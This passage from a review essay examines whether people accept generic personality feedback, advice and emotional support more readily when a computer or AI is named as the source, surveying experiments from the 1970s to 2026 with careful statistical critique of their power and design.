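These figures are very hard to reconcile with that description. In a simple comparison of two groups of 29, a gap of 1.11 points is significant unless the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary, exceeds about 2.1. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings with these averages must have a standard deviation below 2, and it would come close to 2 only if everyone answered either 1 or 5. Dickson and Kelly do not give the scale, and a wider one would allow more variation. Still, Snyder had found a gap of only 0.32 significant in 1974 with groups of about the same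 size.

The most likely explanation is a misprint. If the fellow student's mean was really 3.37, for example, the three sources would have had almost equal means. The review contains at least one other doubtful number. It gives the same mean, 4.54 from 26 people, for the projective test in both Snyder's 1974 experiment and the 1976 experiment with handwriting and astrology. That mean is hard to believe for the 1976 experiment because it would put the projective test a full point above the other methods, yet Snyder, Larsen and Bloom reported no difference.

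If 2.37 is correct, status made a large difference in this experiment and the computer ranked with the psychologist. If it is wrong, all three sources may have done equally well. The comparison with the fellow student therefore needs checking against the figure in Orpen and Jamotte's own paper, but the tie between the computer and the psychologist doesn't depend on it.

Baillargeon and Danis published a more elaborate experiment in 1984. Dickson and Kelly regretted that the published report gave no means, but Danis's thesis includes them. Her participants were 44 psychology undergraduates who took a fake 50-question personality test. Half took it on paper and half on terminals connected to a central computer, because Danis wanted to make the computer's involvement more vivid than Snyder and Larson had.

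A week later she told the computer group that the computer had analysed their answers and written a report, and gave them printouts. She told the others that she had done this herself, and gave them reports in neat handwriting. Each report carried the student's name, age and sex above 11 statements, in either the favourable or the unfavourable version Halperin had used. The students rated the whole report from 1 to 9, then how true each statement was of themselves, and finally how true it was of most people.

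Danis expected the computer to do better, especially with unfavourable reports. Her published means are 5.69 for the computer and 5.63 for the human, but they average the ratings for oneself with the ratings for other people. The Barnum effect concerns only the ratings for oneself, and the individual scores in the thesis make it possible to calculate those separately:

| Version of the report | Named source: computer | Named source: human experimenter |
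|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 7.23 | 7.35 |
| Unfavourable | 5.08 | 4.75 |

Averaged over both versions, the computer led by 0.10 points. The 95% confidence interval, again calculated from the individual scores, is about −0.7 to 0.9. But favourability made a difference of more than two points, so the students were paying attention to what they read.

On average, people rated unfavourable reports 0.33 higher when the named source was a computer rather than a human. Danis predicted a difference in this direction, but with 11 people in each group, the interval runs from about −1.1 to 1.7. Individual ratings in the human group ranged from 1.9 to 8.1. If Halperin was right, the source's status should matter most for unfavourable feedback, where the experiment was least able to detect an effect.

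Danis offers two explanations for the missing effect. The students may not have thought of the computer and the experimenter in terms of prestige, or they may have given the two about equal prestige. She had no measure of prestige that could decide between these explanations. She also suggests that psychologists might cite her results in favour of using computers more widely, but that would be a weak argument, because equal acceptance of a fake report is not evidence of the quality of real ones.

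In *Computer assessment of personality*, Standing and Keays (1986) asked 64 people which of 66 traits they possessed. Three weeks later, each person saw either a plain list of traits or a computerised profile, based on either their own answers or someone else's. People who saw someone else's list or profile rated it as highly as those who saw their own, and profiles scored no higher than lists. Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not test the effect of a computer label.

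Standing and Keays attribute people's acceptance of generic feedback to general gullibility rather than to the impressiveness of psychological tests. Their results are some evidence against a strong effect of such tests, since participants accepted a computerised profile no more readily than a bare list. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the profile and the list also differed in wording, and no participants read the same profile under a psychologist's name.

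A later study did measure people's confidence in computers beforehand. Rutledge (1995), in *Students' sophistication level and confidence in testing procedures predicts susceptibility*, asked 35 students at the University of Alaska to rate their confidence in three sources from 1 to 10. On average, they gave a psychologist with a doctorate 7.2, a clinician with a master's degree 5.5 and a computer 4.9. The students then answered a real personality questionnaire, believing that one of the three would interpret it, and received either Forer's sketch or a more flattering version.

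Students' acceptance of the sketch did not appear to reflect these opinions. Rutledge averaged their ratings of how accurate the sketch was and how well it described them as unique individuals, and found no significant difference between the sources. However, students with more confidence in the three sources overall gave higher accuracy ratings, averaging 85.9% against 72.2% for those with less. Rutledge measured confidence before giving the feedback, so the feedback cannot have caused it, but a habit of giving high ratings could explain both the confidence and the accuracy scores.

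The students trusted the computer significantly less than the psychologist, but they apparently didn't discount the description attributed to it. This suggests that people's opinion of a source need not affect how they judge a description that seems to fit them, though the evidence is limited because there were only about 12 people for each source.

### What these experiments could have missed

To see how small a difference these experiments could detect, suppose that a researcher compares two groups of *n* people each and measures differences in standard deviations. Chance alone makes the gap between the two averages vary with a standard error of √(2/*n*). To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the observed gap must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to clear that threshold, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which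 makes 2.8 in all:

$$\text{smallest detectable difference} \approx 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

An experiment with 29 people per group would miss a true difference of 0.74 standard deviations one time in five, and would miss smaller differences more often. That difference is large enough that the average person in the more accepting group would give a higher rating than about 77% of the other group.

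| Comparison | People per group | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist and inexperienced students (Ulrich and colleagues) | 57 and 79 | 0.49 |
| Psychologist and graduate student (Snyder and Larson) | 20 | 0.89 |
| Computer and psychologist (Orpen and Jamotte) | 29 | 0.74 |
| Computer and experimenter (Danis) | 22 | 0.84 |
| Computer and experimenter, unfavourable reports only (Danis) | 11 | 1.19 |
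| Computer and psychologist (Rutledge) | About 12 | 1.14 |

(For groups of unequal size, the sum of 1/*n* for the two groups replaces 2/*n*.)

In Danis's experiment, 0.84 standard deviations is about 1.1 points on the nine-point scale, so a computer label that raised acceptance by half a point would usually have gone undetected. Reliably detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 people per group, and detecting a fifth of a standard deviation takes 392. None of the computer experiments had close to 63 people per group.

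If the results of Orpen and Jamotte and of Danis are combined and weighted by sample size, the computer's advantage over the human expert or experimenter is less than 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.35 to 0.42. This is a crude estimate from two small groups of students, and it relies on a review that probably misreports another of Orpen and Jamotte's means. It makes a very large advantage for the computer unlikely, but a moderate advantage or penalty remains possible, and either would matter to someone selling thousands of reports.

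Another limitation of the experiments is that they tested students, while Matarazzo and Lanyon were worried about the aura's effect on practitioners who bought and used computer reports. The students read descriptions of themselves, which they could compare with their own memories. A doctor reading about a new patient has much less to check the report against, and may have to rely more on the reputation of the person or computer that produced it.

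## Generic feedback presented as the work of an AI

Few participants in the computer experiments of the 1970s and 1980s are likely to have encountered a machine that wrote about people. Chatbots now do this on request, and researchers have started to give people generic feedback that they attribute to an AI or an algorithm. These newer experiments are strong evidence that many people accept such feedback, but much weaker evidence that they accept it because of the AI label.

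### Investment forecasts from an AI, a star chart and a personality test

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions attributed to an AI, astrology and a personality test. Its 238 participants gave the date, time and place of their birth, took a short test based on the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire, and invested $10,000 of virtual money over ten rounds of a game. They then read three predictions of how they would invest in future, one attributed to each source. They believed the predictions drew on their answers and their play, but the researchers had written all the texts in advance.

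Half of the participants read favourable predictions that they were rational rather than emotional investors and would earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would earn below-average returns. Each person got the same version from all three sources. These texts are less vague than Forer's sketch because each describes the reader as either rational or impulsive, so someone who knows that they invest on impulse could reasonably reject the favourable one.

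Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 on its validity, its personalisation, the reliability of its source and its usefulness. The AI prediction scored 5.10 for validity, as estimated by a statistical model for a woman with a bachelor's degree who read the favourable version. Astrology scored 0.66 lower. The personality test scored 0.07 higher than the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.32, so the AI is unlikely to have outscored the test by more than about 0.2 points. The older computer experiments were all much less precise.

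Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 lower, which puts the estimate for the AI at 3.91, just below the neutral point of the scale. Participants seem to have been convinced mainly by the flattering predictions, although Lee and colleagues conclude that they generally found the fictitious predictions convincing. Flattery need not be the only cause of the gap, since most people may honestly think of themselves as sensible with money. Lee reports in a master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), that favourable predictions also did better on the other three measures. That analysis appears to use the same 238 people, so it isn't a replication.

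The effect of favourability did not differ detectably between the three sources. Halperin found that people accept an unflattering description less readily from someone who seems unqualified. If that were a general rule, favourability should have mattered more for astrology than for the AI.

### Judging the source and judging the description

The gap between the AI and astrology depended on the question. The same statistical model gives these estimates for readers of the favourable version:

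| Measure and example statement | AI | Astrology | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation: "The prediction describes me very well" | 5.33 | 4.90 | 0.43 |
| Validity: "The prediction is accurate" | 5.10 | 4.44 | 0.66 |
| Reliability: "I trust the source of the prediction" | 4.19 | 3.22 | 0.97 |

The gap was more than twice as large when participants judged the source as when they judged how well the text described them. Similarly, Rutledge's students in 1995 trusted a psychologist more than a computer but accepted the same sketch about equally from both. The personalisation statements are closest to what Forer and his successors measured, and even astrology scored well above the neutral point on them.

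Lee still found a difference of 0.43, whereas in 1976 Snyder, Larsen and Bloom found none between astrology and a psychological test. One possible reason is that Lee's participants saw all three sources, which makes comparison more likely, while each participant in the older experiment heard about only one.

The predictions also differed in more than their labels, because each opened with its own introduction. The astrological one described the Moon approaching "the stoic Saturn", and the AI one claimed to turn the reader's "clicks, likes, and digital whispers" into a map of their future choices. The AI introduction therefore made a vivid claim of personalisation as well as naming AI as the source. Participants could also sensibly prefer the AI's prediction without having any special regard for AI. They had just spent ten rounds investing, and a record of how someone invests is better evidence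 of how they will invest than their date of birth is.

Every prediction in the experiment had a named source, and none of the sources was a human expert. The personality test came closest, but its text referred to a Myers-Briggs profile and mentioned no psychologist. The AI label did better than the astrology label and about as well as the personality-test label. The experiment does not show whether the AI label raised acceptance, lowered it or made no difference compared with no label.

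### Whether belief in AI resembles superstition

Lee and colleagues mainly studied which people believe AI predictions. With other characteristics held constant, participants rated the AI's prediction 0.31 points higher on average for each extra point they gave the astrological prediction, and 0.46 points higher for each extra point they gave the personality test. The researchers had reasoned that if people approached AI more rationally than astrology, those who believed one would be less inclined to believe the other. They interpret the result as "rational superstition", a belief in technology that rests more on intuition than on evidence.

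But the correlation could easily arise without any superstition. Suppose Anna is careful with money and Ben is impulsive. Anna rates the favourable prediction 6 when it comes from an AI and 5 when it comes from astrology, while Ben rates the same predictions 3 and 2. Both think less of astrology than of AI, by the same amount. The ratings still correlate because the two predictions contain much the same description, which fits Anna better, so she rates both higher than Ben does.

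A general tendency to agree would produce the same pattern, since agreement counted as acceptance on all eight statements that participants rated. The split between favourable and unfavourable versions would also produce it, since it moved the ratings of all three sources up or down together. Lee and colleagues controlled for the version in their main model but don't list it among the controls in this analysis.

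The links with paranormal belief have a similar weakness. Agreement counted as belief on all 15 statements in this questionnaire too, so people who agree easily would score high on both measures. The statements covered topics such as black cats, reincarnation, God and horoscopes, and participants' total scores ran from 15 to 95. Each extra point went with a rise of 0.02 in the AI prediction's validity rating, or about 0.4 for a difference of one standard deviation. The link was stronger for astrology, as expected from a questionnaire that asks about horoscopes. It was about as strong for the personality test as for the AI, so it doesn't seem specific to AI.

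People with a better opinion of AI also rated its prediction as more valid, by about 0.35 points for each standard deviation, and its source as more reliable, by about 0.6 points. The link with validity was weaker for the astrological prediction. This is evidence against a mere habit of agreeing, which should raise the ratings of every source equally. But the link was no weaker for the personality test, so people who like AI may be more willing to believe any prediction that sounds scientific.

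The direction of these links is also uncertain, because participants answered the questionnaires about AI and the paranormal only after they had rated the predictions. Neither gullibility nor a preference for analytical thinking had a detectable link with validity ratings. Lee and colleagues caution that the order may have affected their measure of gullibility, since people who have just endorsed a prediction may not want to admit that they are easily fooled. Validity ratings rose with interest in the topic, by 0.27 for each extra point on a five-point scale of interest in one's own investing, whatever the source of the prediction.

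A prediction with no named source would have been useful here too. If people with strong paranormal beliefs accepted it as readily as the one attributed to an AI, their acceptance of the AI version would not be evidence of how they regard AI.

### A generic report as a way to make an algorithm credible

In the older experiments, people thought better of a method once they had accepted its description of them. Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, used this effect to encourage participants to take a fictitious algorithm seriously. All four of their experiments began with dummy personality questions, followed by a vague report that was the same for everyone. On average, participants rated the algorithm's accuracy 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9.

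The algorithm then recommended people to them. In the first experiment, 441 participants saw photographs of eight invented political candidates for two seconds each and rated how willing they would be to vote for them. For about half of the participants, four of the photographs had a badge labelling the candidate as more than 90% compatible with their profile. The researchers rotated the photographs between the recommended and unrecommended sets, so the candidates' looks couldn't explain the badge's effect. Participants who saw the badges preferred the recommended candidates by 0.56 standard deviations, while those who saw no badges had no detectable preference between the same two sets. A later experiment with different photographs found a similar effect of 0.49 standard deviations.

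Recommendations of possible dates had less influence. In two experiments the badge raised people's willingness to send a message by 0.24 and 0.21 standard deviations, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Agudo and Matute conclude that explicit recommendations are effective in politics and that dating decisions resist them. Two gains of similar size in the same direction look more like a weak effect than no effect, however. (The researchers also tried a covert method, which was to show some faces several times beforehand. This made people keener on those faces as dates but had no significant effect on their votes. It involved no label.)

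These results go beyond ratings of accuracy, because a recommendation from a supposedly personal algorithm changed what people said they would do. Every participant received the generic report, so the results don't show whether it contributed to that change. Nor do they show that people followed the badges because an algorithm had issued them, since no participant saw the same badge from a human adviser or from no named source. People with only two seconds and a face to go on might follow almost any hint. A researcher could measure the report's contribution by giving it to a random half of the participants and showing all of them the same badges.

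### Random and reinterpreted readings of emotion

People know more about their own feelings than about how they will invest, so they should be harder to mislead about their feelings. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked participants to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, the page showed a gauge moving between negative and positive, captioned as an algorithm's assessment of their writing.

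The gauge actually moved at random with each word of more than four letters. It stayed still for words such as "the" and "of", so it appeared to respond to the meaningful ones. Its small movements added up to a drift in one direction. Participants gave it a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many called it accurate as inaccurate.

Only 12 people took part, and the first four knew the researchers and helped them refine the system, so these figures don't show how most people would respond. The participants' comments on the gauge are more informative. Several had tested it by typing particular words. One saw it rise after "father" and inferred that it associated family with something nice. Another excused its performance by saying they hadn't given it enough to work with. Three wrote as if the algorithm might detect feelings that their words didn't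 show. On that view, a mismatch between the gauge and the text would be evidence of unusual insight.

A random gauge, like a statement that covers two opposite possibilities, can easily seem accurate. It can move in only two directions, so it will match the overall mood of about half the writers by chance. Someone who has written about both good and bad events can find support for either reading. The result is therefore less surprising than it sounds. It also doesn't show what mentioning an algorithm added, because nobody saw the same gauge without that explanation.

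Springer and colleagues also describe an earlier system, KnowMe, which inferred personality from people's real social media posts. Users could correct its descriptions of them but hesitated to, even when they disagreed, and some deferred to the system about who they were.

*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), a larger experiment on feelings, did include a neutral presentation. A system showed 64 participants measurements of the skin's electrical activity, which rises with arousal. It described the measurements as a sign of being "alert and engaged", described them as a sign of stress, or gave no interpretation. The framing significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions, and some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their feelings.

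This was a change in belief and not just a rating of accuracy. However, the measurements were genuine, and the experiment compared different interpretations of them. To measure a label effect, it would have had to attribute the same interpretation to different sources.

### How people use AI fortune-tellers

Outside experiments, people disappointed by a chatbot's description of them can question it or ask for another. Two studies of fortune-telling in China show how they do this. Users ask chatbots such as DeepSeek about romance, careers and exams, often through traditional systems such as Bazi, which interprets the date and hour of birth.

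Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, classified 1,045 social media posts about fortune readings by these models. About 61% of the posts were positive, but only 28% expressed trust in the readings, while 36% expressed doubt about their credibility and 6% outright distrust. Posters commonly suspected that the model was being nice on purpose. The percentages can't be generalised to all users, because people whose prediction came true have a better story to post and most of the sample came from top search results.

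Lin and colleagues also interviewed 20 users. Several found the readings vague, and some supplied the specifics themselves. One person took a warning to pay attention to their kidneys as advice to go to bed earlier. Vague wording works the same way in Forer's sketch, but here a user described the process. In trial sessions, 17 of the 20 noticed the model adapting its answers to their tone and hopes, for instance by following a mention of setbacks with a promise that things would soon improve. Two users expected or readily accepted this, while two others wanted a more neutral tone, which they thought would make the readings more credible.

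Seventeen interviewees also rated their confidence about a future outcome, from 0 to 100%, before and after a reading. Five did not change their rating. The average change was 9.53 points, which probably includes those five, since the paper gives the smallest change as 0. There was no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from spending part of an hour-long interview thinking about the question.

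In *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 interviews and 1,842 posts and comments. They found that some people who disliked a reading repeated or slightly reworded their question until the answer suited them. One business owner made the AI tell his fortune "again and again until I'm happy with it".

Repetition can raise acceptance a great deal without any increase in trust. Suppose that each reading has a 40% chance of satisfying a user, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three readings will do so is

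$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^3 = 0.784$$

or about 78%. An experimenter who shows everyone a single reading would record an acceptance rate of 40%, while a survey that asked people whether they had ended up with a reading they believed could find nearly twice that. Both figures would be correct, and neither would depend on the label.

The interviews also suggest that an AI label raises several expectations at once. One of Ling's participants considered AI more neutral than a human fortune-teller, who might say what clients want to hear, but complained that its responses seemed to come from a preset model and were not tailored to them. Others missed the ritual and mystery of a human reading, or found the answers too predictably hopeful. The praise for neutrality is hard to reconcile with what Lin's interviewees noticed, which is a reason to ask readers what they think an AI label means instead of assuming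 they all agree.

Both studies describe people who knowingly chose to consult an AI. Neither compares their reactions with reactions to the same reading attributed to a human fortune-teller or to no named source, so neither isolates the effect of the AI label. The accounts of vague and flattering answers come from users, and the researchers did not measure these qualities in the texts. Researchers could measure how generic a reading is by having a stranger rate it as a description of themselves. If it suited the stranger as well as the user, the personal details in the prompt would have contributed little.

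### The comparison these experiments lack

None of these experiments, from Snyder and Larson's in 1972 to Lee's in 2024, compared responses to the same generic profile with an AI label, a human label and no label. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether people accept generic feedback more readily when they believe an AI produced it. The results so far suggest that people accept such feedback about as readily from a computer or an AI as from other respectable sources. They don't show whether people accept it more readily when it is attributed to a computer or an AI than when no source is named.

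Recruiting enough people for such an experiment should not be very difficult. Three groups of 392 people, or 1,176 in total, would be enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Agudo and Matute recruited 1,339 people across their four experiments.

A harder problem is that the unlabelled group will make their own assumptions about who or what wrote their profiles. Someone who sees a profile a second after finishing an online questionnaire will probably conclude that a program wrote it, and would struggle to believe that a psychologist did. A delay like the week Danis waited before returning her reports would make all three conditions believable today. The researcher could also ask the unlabelled group afterwards who or what they thought had produced their profiles.

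## AI labels on real feedback, emotional support and advice

People can act on a manager's review, an answer to a health question or comments on a therapy exercise, whereas they can do little with a generic profile of themselves except agree or disagree. Researchers can therefore test whether an AI label changes what people do with this feedback and advice, as well as how they rate it. Most of the experiments compare an AI label with a human one, but a few also include unlabelled outputs.

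### Advice that readers preferred until they saw the label

*AI Aversion?* (Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad, 2026) used real mental health questions that young Norwegians had sent to ung.no, a government-funded advice service. It paired health professionals' published answers from the site with answers from ChatGPT. Each of the 440 participants, aged 17 to 21, read two questions with both answers. Of these participants, 216 saw every answer labelled as written by either a health professional or ChatGPT. The other 224 saw the same answers but were told only that they came from an online help service.

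Participants rated each answer's relevance, usefulness and clarity, and whether it would make the person asking feel seen and heard. ChatGPT's unlabelled answers scored higher than the professionals' on all four. ChatGPT's averages were all slightly lower when the answers were labelled, but only the drop for feeling heard, of about 0.23 standard deviations, was statistically significant. Even that drop would not be significant after a standard correction for the eight comparisons the researchers made between the groups.

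Participants also chose which answers they would recommend, and here the labels made a much bigger difference:

| Overall recommendation | Unlabelled | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | 39% | 24% |
| Both | 34% | 31% |
| Health professionals' answers | 27% | 46% |

The share favouring ChatGPT fell by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24. Participants found ChatGPT's advice about as useful as before, yet fewer would pass it on. Part of the reason may be that both answers were labelled, so the professional's label could have attracted people as much as ChatGPT's label put them off. When explaining their choice, 52 participants mentioned the professional's authorship. To isolate the AI label's effect, the researchers would have needed a group that saw a label only on ChatGPT's answers.

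In their written explanations, 42 people in the labelled group complained that ChatGPT's answers were too general, compared with 16 in the unlabelled group. The AI label apparently made the same advice seem less tailored, although such a label may make a personality profile seem more personal.

People in the unlabelled group probably didn't think an AI had written the answers. Only eight of them said that one of ChatGPT's answers seemed to come from an AI, and the phrase "online help service" may well have suggested a human adviser. The comparison may therefore be closer than it appears to one between an AI label and a human label.

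*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Pareek and Jain in which trainee therapists showed a similar pattern. The 84 graduate students in clinical psychology rated three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three written by a customised version of ChatGPT. Without labels, they rated the AI's excerpts higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students gave higher ratings to the excerpts they believed were human. After learning the true sources, they rated the real therapists higher.

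Everyone went through these stages in the same order, so rereading the excerpts could have changed the ratings too. By the last stage the students knew that the researchers had misled them, and as future therapists they had a reason to prefer human therapy. The large reversal is still hard to explain without the labels, but patients may not react the same way. The experiment measured only ratings, and none of the students were seeking help.

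In *Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025), a series of five studies on personal advice, the label had a milder effect. People said they would rather not receive advice from an AI, but they rated ChatGPT's advice as better, more effective and more authentic than advice from people. This advantage was smaller when they knew the advice came from ChatGPT.

When human answers are rated above AI answers under accurate labels, the human label may have raised ratings rather than the AI label lowering them. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Jain and colleagues disclosed whether a human or an AI had written answers about mental health. Ratings of the human answers rose, while those of the AI answers hardly changed. Brandtzaeg and colleagues cite a similar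 2023 finding by Zhang and Gosline. In such cases, an AI label leads to lower ratings than a human label but about the same ratings as no label. The Norwegian ratings don't fit either explanation neatly, since the professionals' scores rose a little and ChatGPT's fell a little.

### Support from something that seems unable to judge

People can also respond better to an AI label than to a human one. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 employed Americans to imagine working in a university bookstore and arriving late because of a traffic jam. Participants heard a recording of their supervisor being rude about it. They then wrote about the encounter to a coworker or an AI system and listened to a recorded message of support, which was identical in both cases.

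Those who believed it came from an AI reported less anxiety afterwards (3.19 on a scale from 1 to 5) than those who believed it came from a coworker (3.73). They also reported less stress and less fear that the source thought badly of them. A second experiment with 1,099 people added a stranger from a support hotline as a third source. Average anxiety was 3.26 with the AI label, 3.50 with the stranger's and 3.59 with the coworker's, so the result held even when participants wouldn't have to face the human again.

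These experiments had no unlabelled group. They measured how people felt, which is only indirect evidence about acceptance, because someone can feel calmer without believing the message or intending to follow it. The label could also have affected participants' feelings before they received any support, because they knew whom or what they were writing to, and describing a humiliating scene to a coworker may itself be stressful.

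Two further experiments used live conversations with the same chatbot, which half of the participants believed was a trained person at a support hotline. In one, 294 people rated how much they could count on this kind of support after unpleasant encounters. The average was 3.00 with the AI label and 2.59 with the human label. In the other, 499 people rated the chatbot's empathy from 0 to 100, where 50 meant as much as they had expected. It scored 71.9 when labelled as AI and 65.5 when labelled as human. This question measures surprise as much as quality, since participants had expected far less empathy from AI than from people.

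The wording of the conversations differed, although both groups used about as much emotional language. Some participants in the human group may also have doubted that a person was typing, which could have made the supposed hotline worker seem insincere. If so, the AI label had an advantage partly because it was believable.

Raveendhran and Foulk also compared AI with real people under accurate labels. Among 448 participants, those who received an AI's reply again worried less about being judged, but they felt no better overall. In another experiment with 401 people, the two kinds of support seemed equally effective. The human supporters were other people recruited online, so these comparisons mix the effect of the label with any difference in how well people and the AI wrote.

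People can reasonably feel both less understood and less judged by an AI. The AI label's advantage when the support was identical therefore need not contradict the experiment by Yin and colleagues that Raveendhran and Foulk cite, in which an AI label made people feel less heard. A study that measures only whether people feel understood will make the label look worse than one that measures only whether they feel judged.

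### Whether people would follow the advice

Emotional support can work without the recipient doing anything, but health advice is useful mainly if people follow it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared advice attributed to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The 1,502 American participants read invented conversations in which someone asked for advice, for example about eating eggs with high cholesterol or whether chest discomfort needed emergency care. The advice was the same for each source, and every participant saw a named source.

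In *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026), participants rated the credibility of advice on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 for advice from the human nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. Participants were also more willing to follow the human nurse. Calling the AI a nurse didn't raise its rating, since the difference between the AI nurse and ChatGPT was within chance.

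Landrum and colleagues also varied whether medically accurate advice matched what most people would expect. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, and this 0.34 gap is about as large as the one between the human nurse and either AI. Someone who distrusts a correct but surprising answer from an AI may therefore be reacting to the answer as much as to its source. The gap between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was larger in the chest-discomfort scenario, where ignoring good advice could be dangerous.

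An exploratory analysis suggests that the label's effect also depends on the reader. People who were sceptical of conventional medicine considered the AI nurse and the human nurse equally competent, while less sceptical people thought the AI nurse was much less competent than the human one. Landrum told Dolan that her team was checking this in another study.

Feedback at work produced a larger gap. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 employees in Hungary to imagine receiving a performance review. It praised their punctuality with deadlines and told them to pay more attention to discussions and communication. The text was always the same, but participants read one of four accounts of how their manager produced feedback. There was no unlabelled group. These are some of the average reactions on scales from 1 to 7:

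| Reaction | Manager wrote it | Manager wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, manager approved it | AI wrote it, manager changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling about the feedback | 4.76 | 4.48 | 4.43 | 3.86 |
| Willingness to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Likelihood of asking the manager for help | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Effect on the relationship with the manager | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |
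| Effect on performance | 5.19 | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.29 |
| Rumination during the day | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.20 | 3.45 |

Rumination, or how much people expected to dwell on the feedback, was the only measure that did not differ significantly between the four groups. Participants apparently expected to think about the AI's feedback just as much, but their willingness to correct the mistake was 1.59 points lower than when the manager had written the review.

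Distrust of AI probably doesn't explain this whole difference. A manager who forwards an AI's assessment unchanged may seem not to care about the employee, and the largest gaps were in how participants judged the manager. They might have reacted similarly if the manager had passed the job to an assistant who barely knew the employee. An AI label doesn't suggest the same lack of care on a report that nobody expected a person to write.

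People's reactions to feedback that the manager wrote and AI refined did not differ significantly from their reactions to purely human feedback. But with 50 and 42 people in those groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. AI-refined feedback averaged lower on every favourable reaction, so a modest penalty is quite possible.

Only 64% of participants correctly recalled how the manager had produced the feedback, and the differences were generally larger among those who did. When many people misread a label, its effect appears smaller than it would if everyone understood it. But the experiment asked only what people thought they would do, and such a prominent description may have led them to guess the answer the researchers expected.

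High ratings under an AI label can mislead when no one rates the same output under a different label. Bauermann, Rotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Medical students' perceptions of AI-based feedback and feedforward on communication skills*, showed 82 medical students a filmed consultation and asked them to imagine being the student in it. An avatar then gave them feedback and recommendations. A physician had written the words, using measurements from an AI tool, but the students believed that everything came from AI. Their median trustworthiness ratings were 4 out of 6 for the feedback and 5 for the recommendations, but they might have rated them higher or lower had they known about the physician.

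### Doubting the author and using the advice

People may think less of an AI as an author without rejecting what it wrote. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023), participants considered AI authors less competent when they knew who or what had written advice on personal and societal problems. But they found the advice about equally useful whatever its source, and were about equally willing to follow or share it.

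People can judge advice like "talk to your sister before the wedding" on its merits, so the author's competence may matter little. They have more reason to care who gave the advice when they can't easily check it, as with advice about chest pain.

But a label can change both how people judge the source and how they use the content. People found the AI nurse's advice less credible and were less likely to follow it, and employees were less willing to change after a review from an AI. The Norwegian study found a gap in the other direction, with the label barely changing ratings of usefulness but considerably changing recommendations. Researchers therefore can't infer what people will do with an output from what they think of its author, or even from how useful they find it.

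Willingness to follow advice is also only a stated intention. In the medical experiment by Reis and colleagues, the label affected participants' intentions but had no observed effect on their behaviour. Employees who say they would ignore an AI's review might behave differently if a promotion depended on it.

### Nine weeks of feedback in therapy

Hlynsson and colleagues ran a trial that went beyond intentions. They treated adults with social anxiety disorder through an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to question anxious thoughts and gradually face situations they fear. Participants in four of the six groups sent in exercises and received written feedback about once a week. The researchers varied both the actual author and what they told participants about it:

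| Group | People assigned | Average belief about the author (0 = certainly AI, 100 = certainly human) |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, human label | 45 | 58.3 |
| Human feedback, AI label | 43 | 30.4 |
| AI feedback, human label | 44 | 34.8 |
| AI feedback, AI label | 44 | 22.3 |
| Course without feedback | 44 | – |
| Waiting list | 43 | – |

A language model wrote the AI feedback, and a psychologist checked each message before sending it but changed none. The therapists did not know which label a participant would see, so they could not adjust their writing to it. The feedback varied with each person's exercises, but random assignment should have made it similar on average under both labels. No group received unlabelled feedback.

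Before the researchers assigned anyone to a group, 349 applicants rated how credible the treatment would be with human feedback and with AI feedback. The human version averaged 35.0 and the AI version 30.0. 74% of applicants rated the human version as more credible, 14% rated the AI version as more credible, and the rest rated the two equally.

After nine weeks, anxiety symptoms were similar whichever label people had seen. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, where lower scores mean less anxiety, people who saw the AI label scored an estimated 0.73 points lower (95% confidence interval −5.52 to 4.06). People whose feedback an AI had actually written scored an estimated 1.15 points higher than those who received human feedback (interval −3.62 to 5.91). The label also did not detectably change how participants rated their working relationship with the writer of their feedback.

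These results suggest that people's doubts about AI before a treatment don't reliably predict how it will go. However, the two measurements are not quite comparable, because the applicants rated both sources, which encourages people to contrast them, while each participant in the trial had only one label. A reduction in symptoms is also only an indirect measure of whether people accepted the feedback, since it results from using the treatment.

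The trial was too small to show that the label makes no difference. The researchers had planned for 480 participants but stopped early with 263, and only 96 of the 176 people who were due to receive feedback completed the final questionnaire. The interval for the label implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. Using the same rule as for the older computer experiments, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect was

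$$2.8 \times 2.4 \approx 6.8 \text{ points}$$

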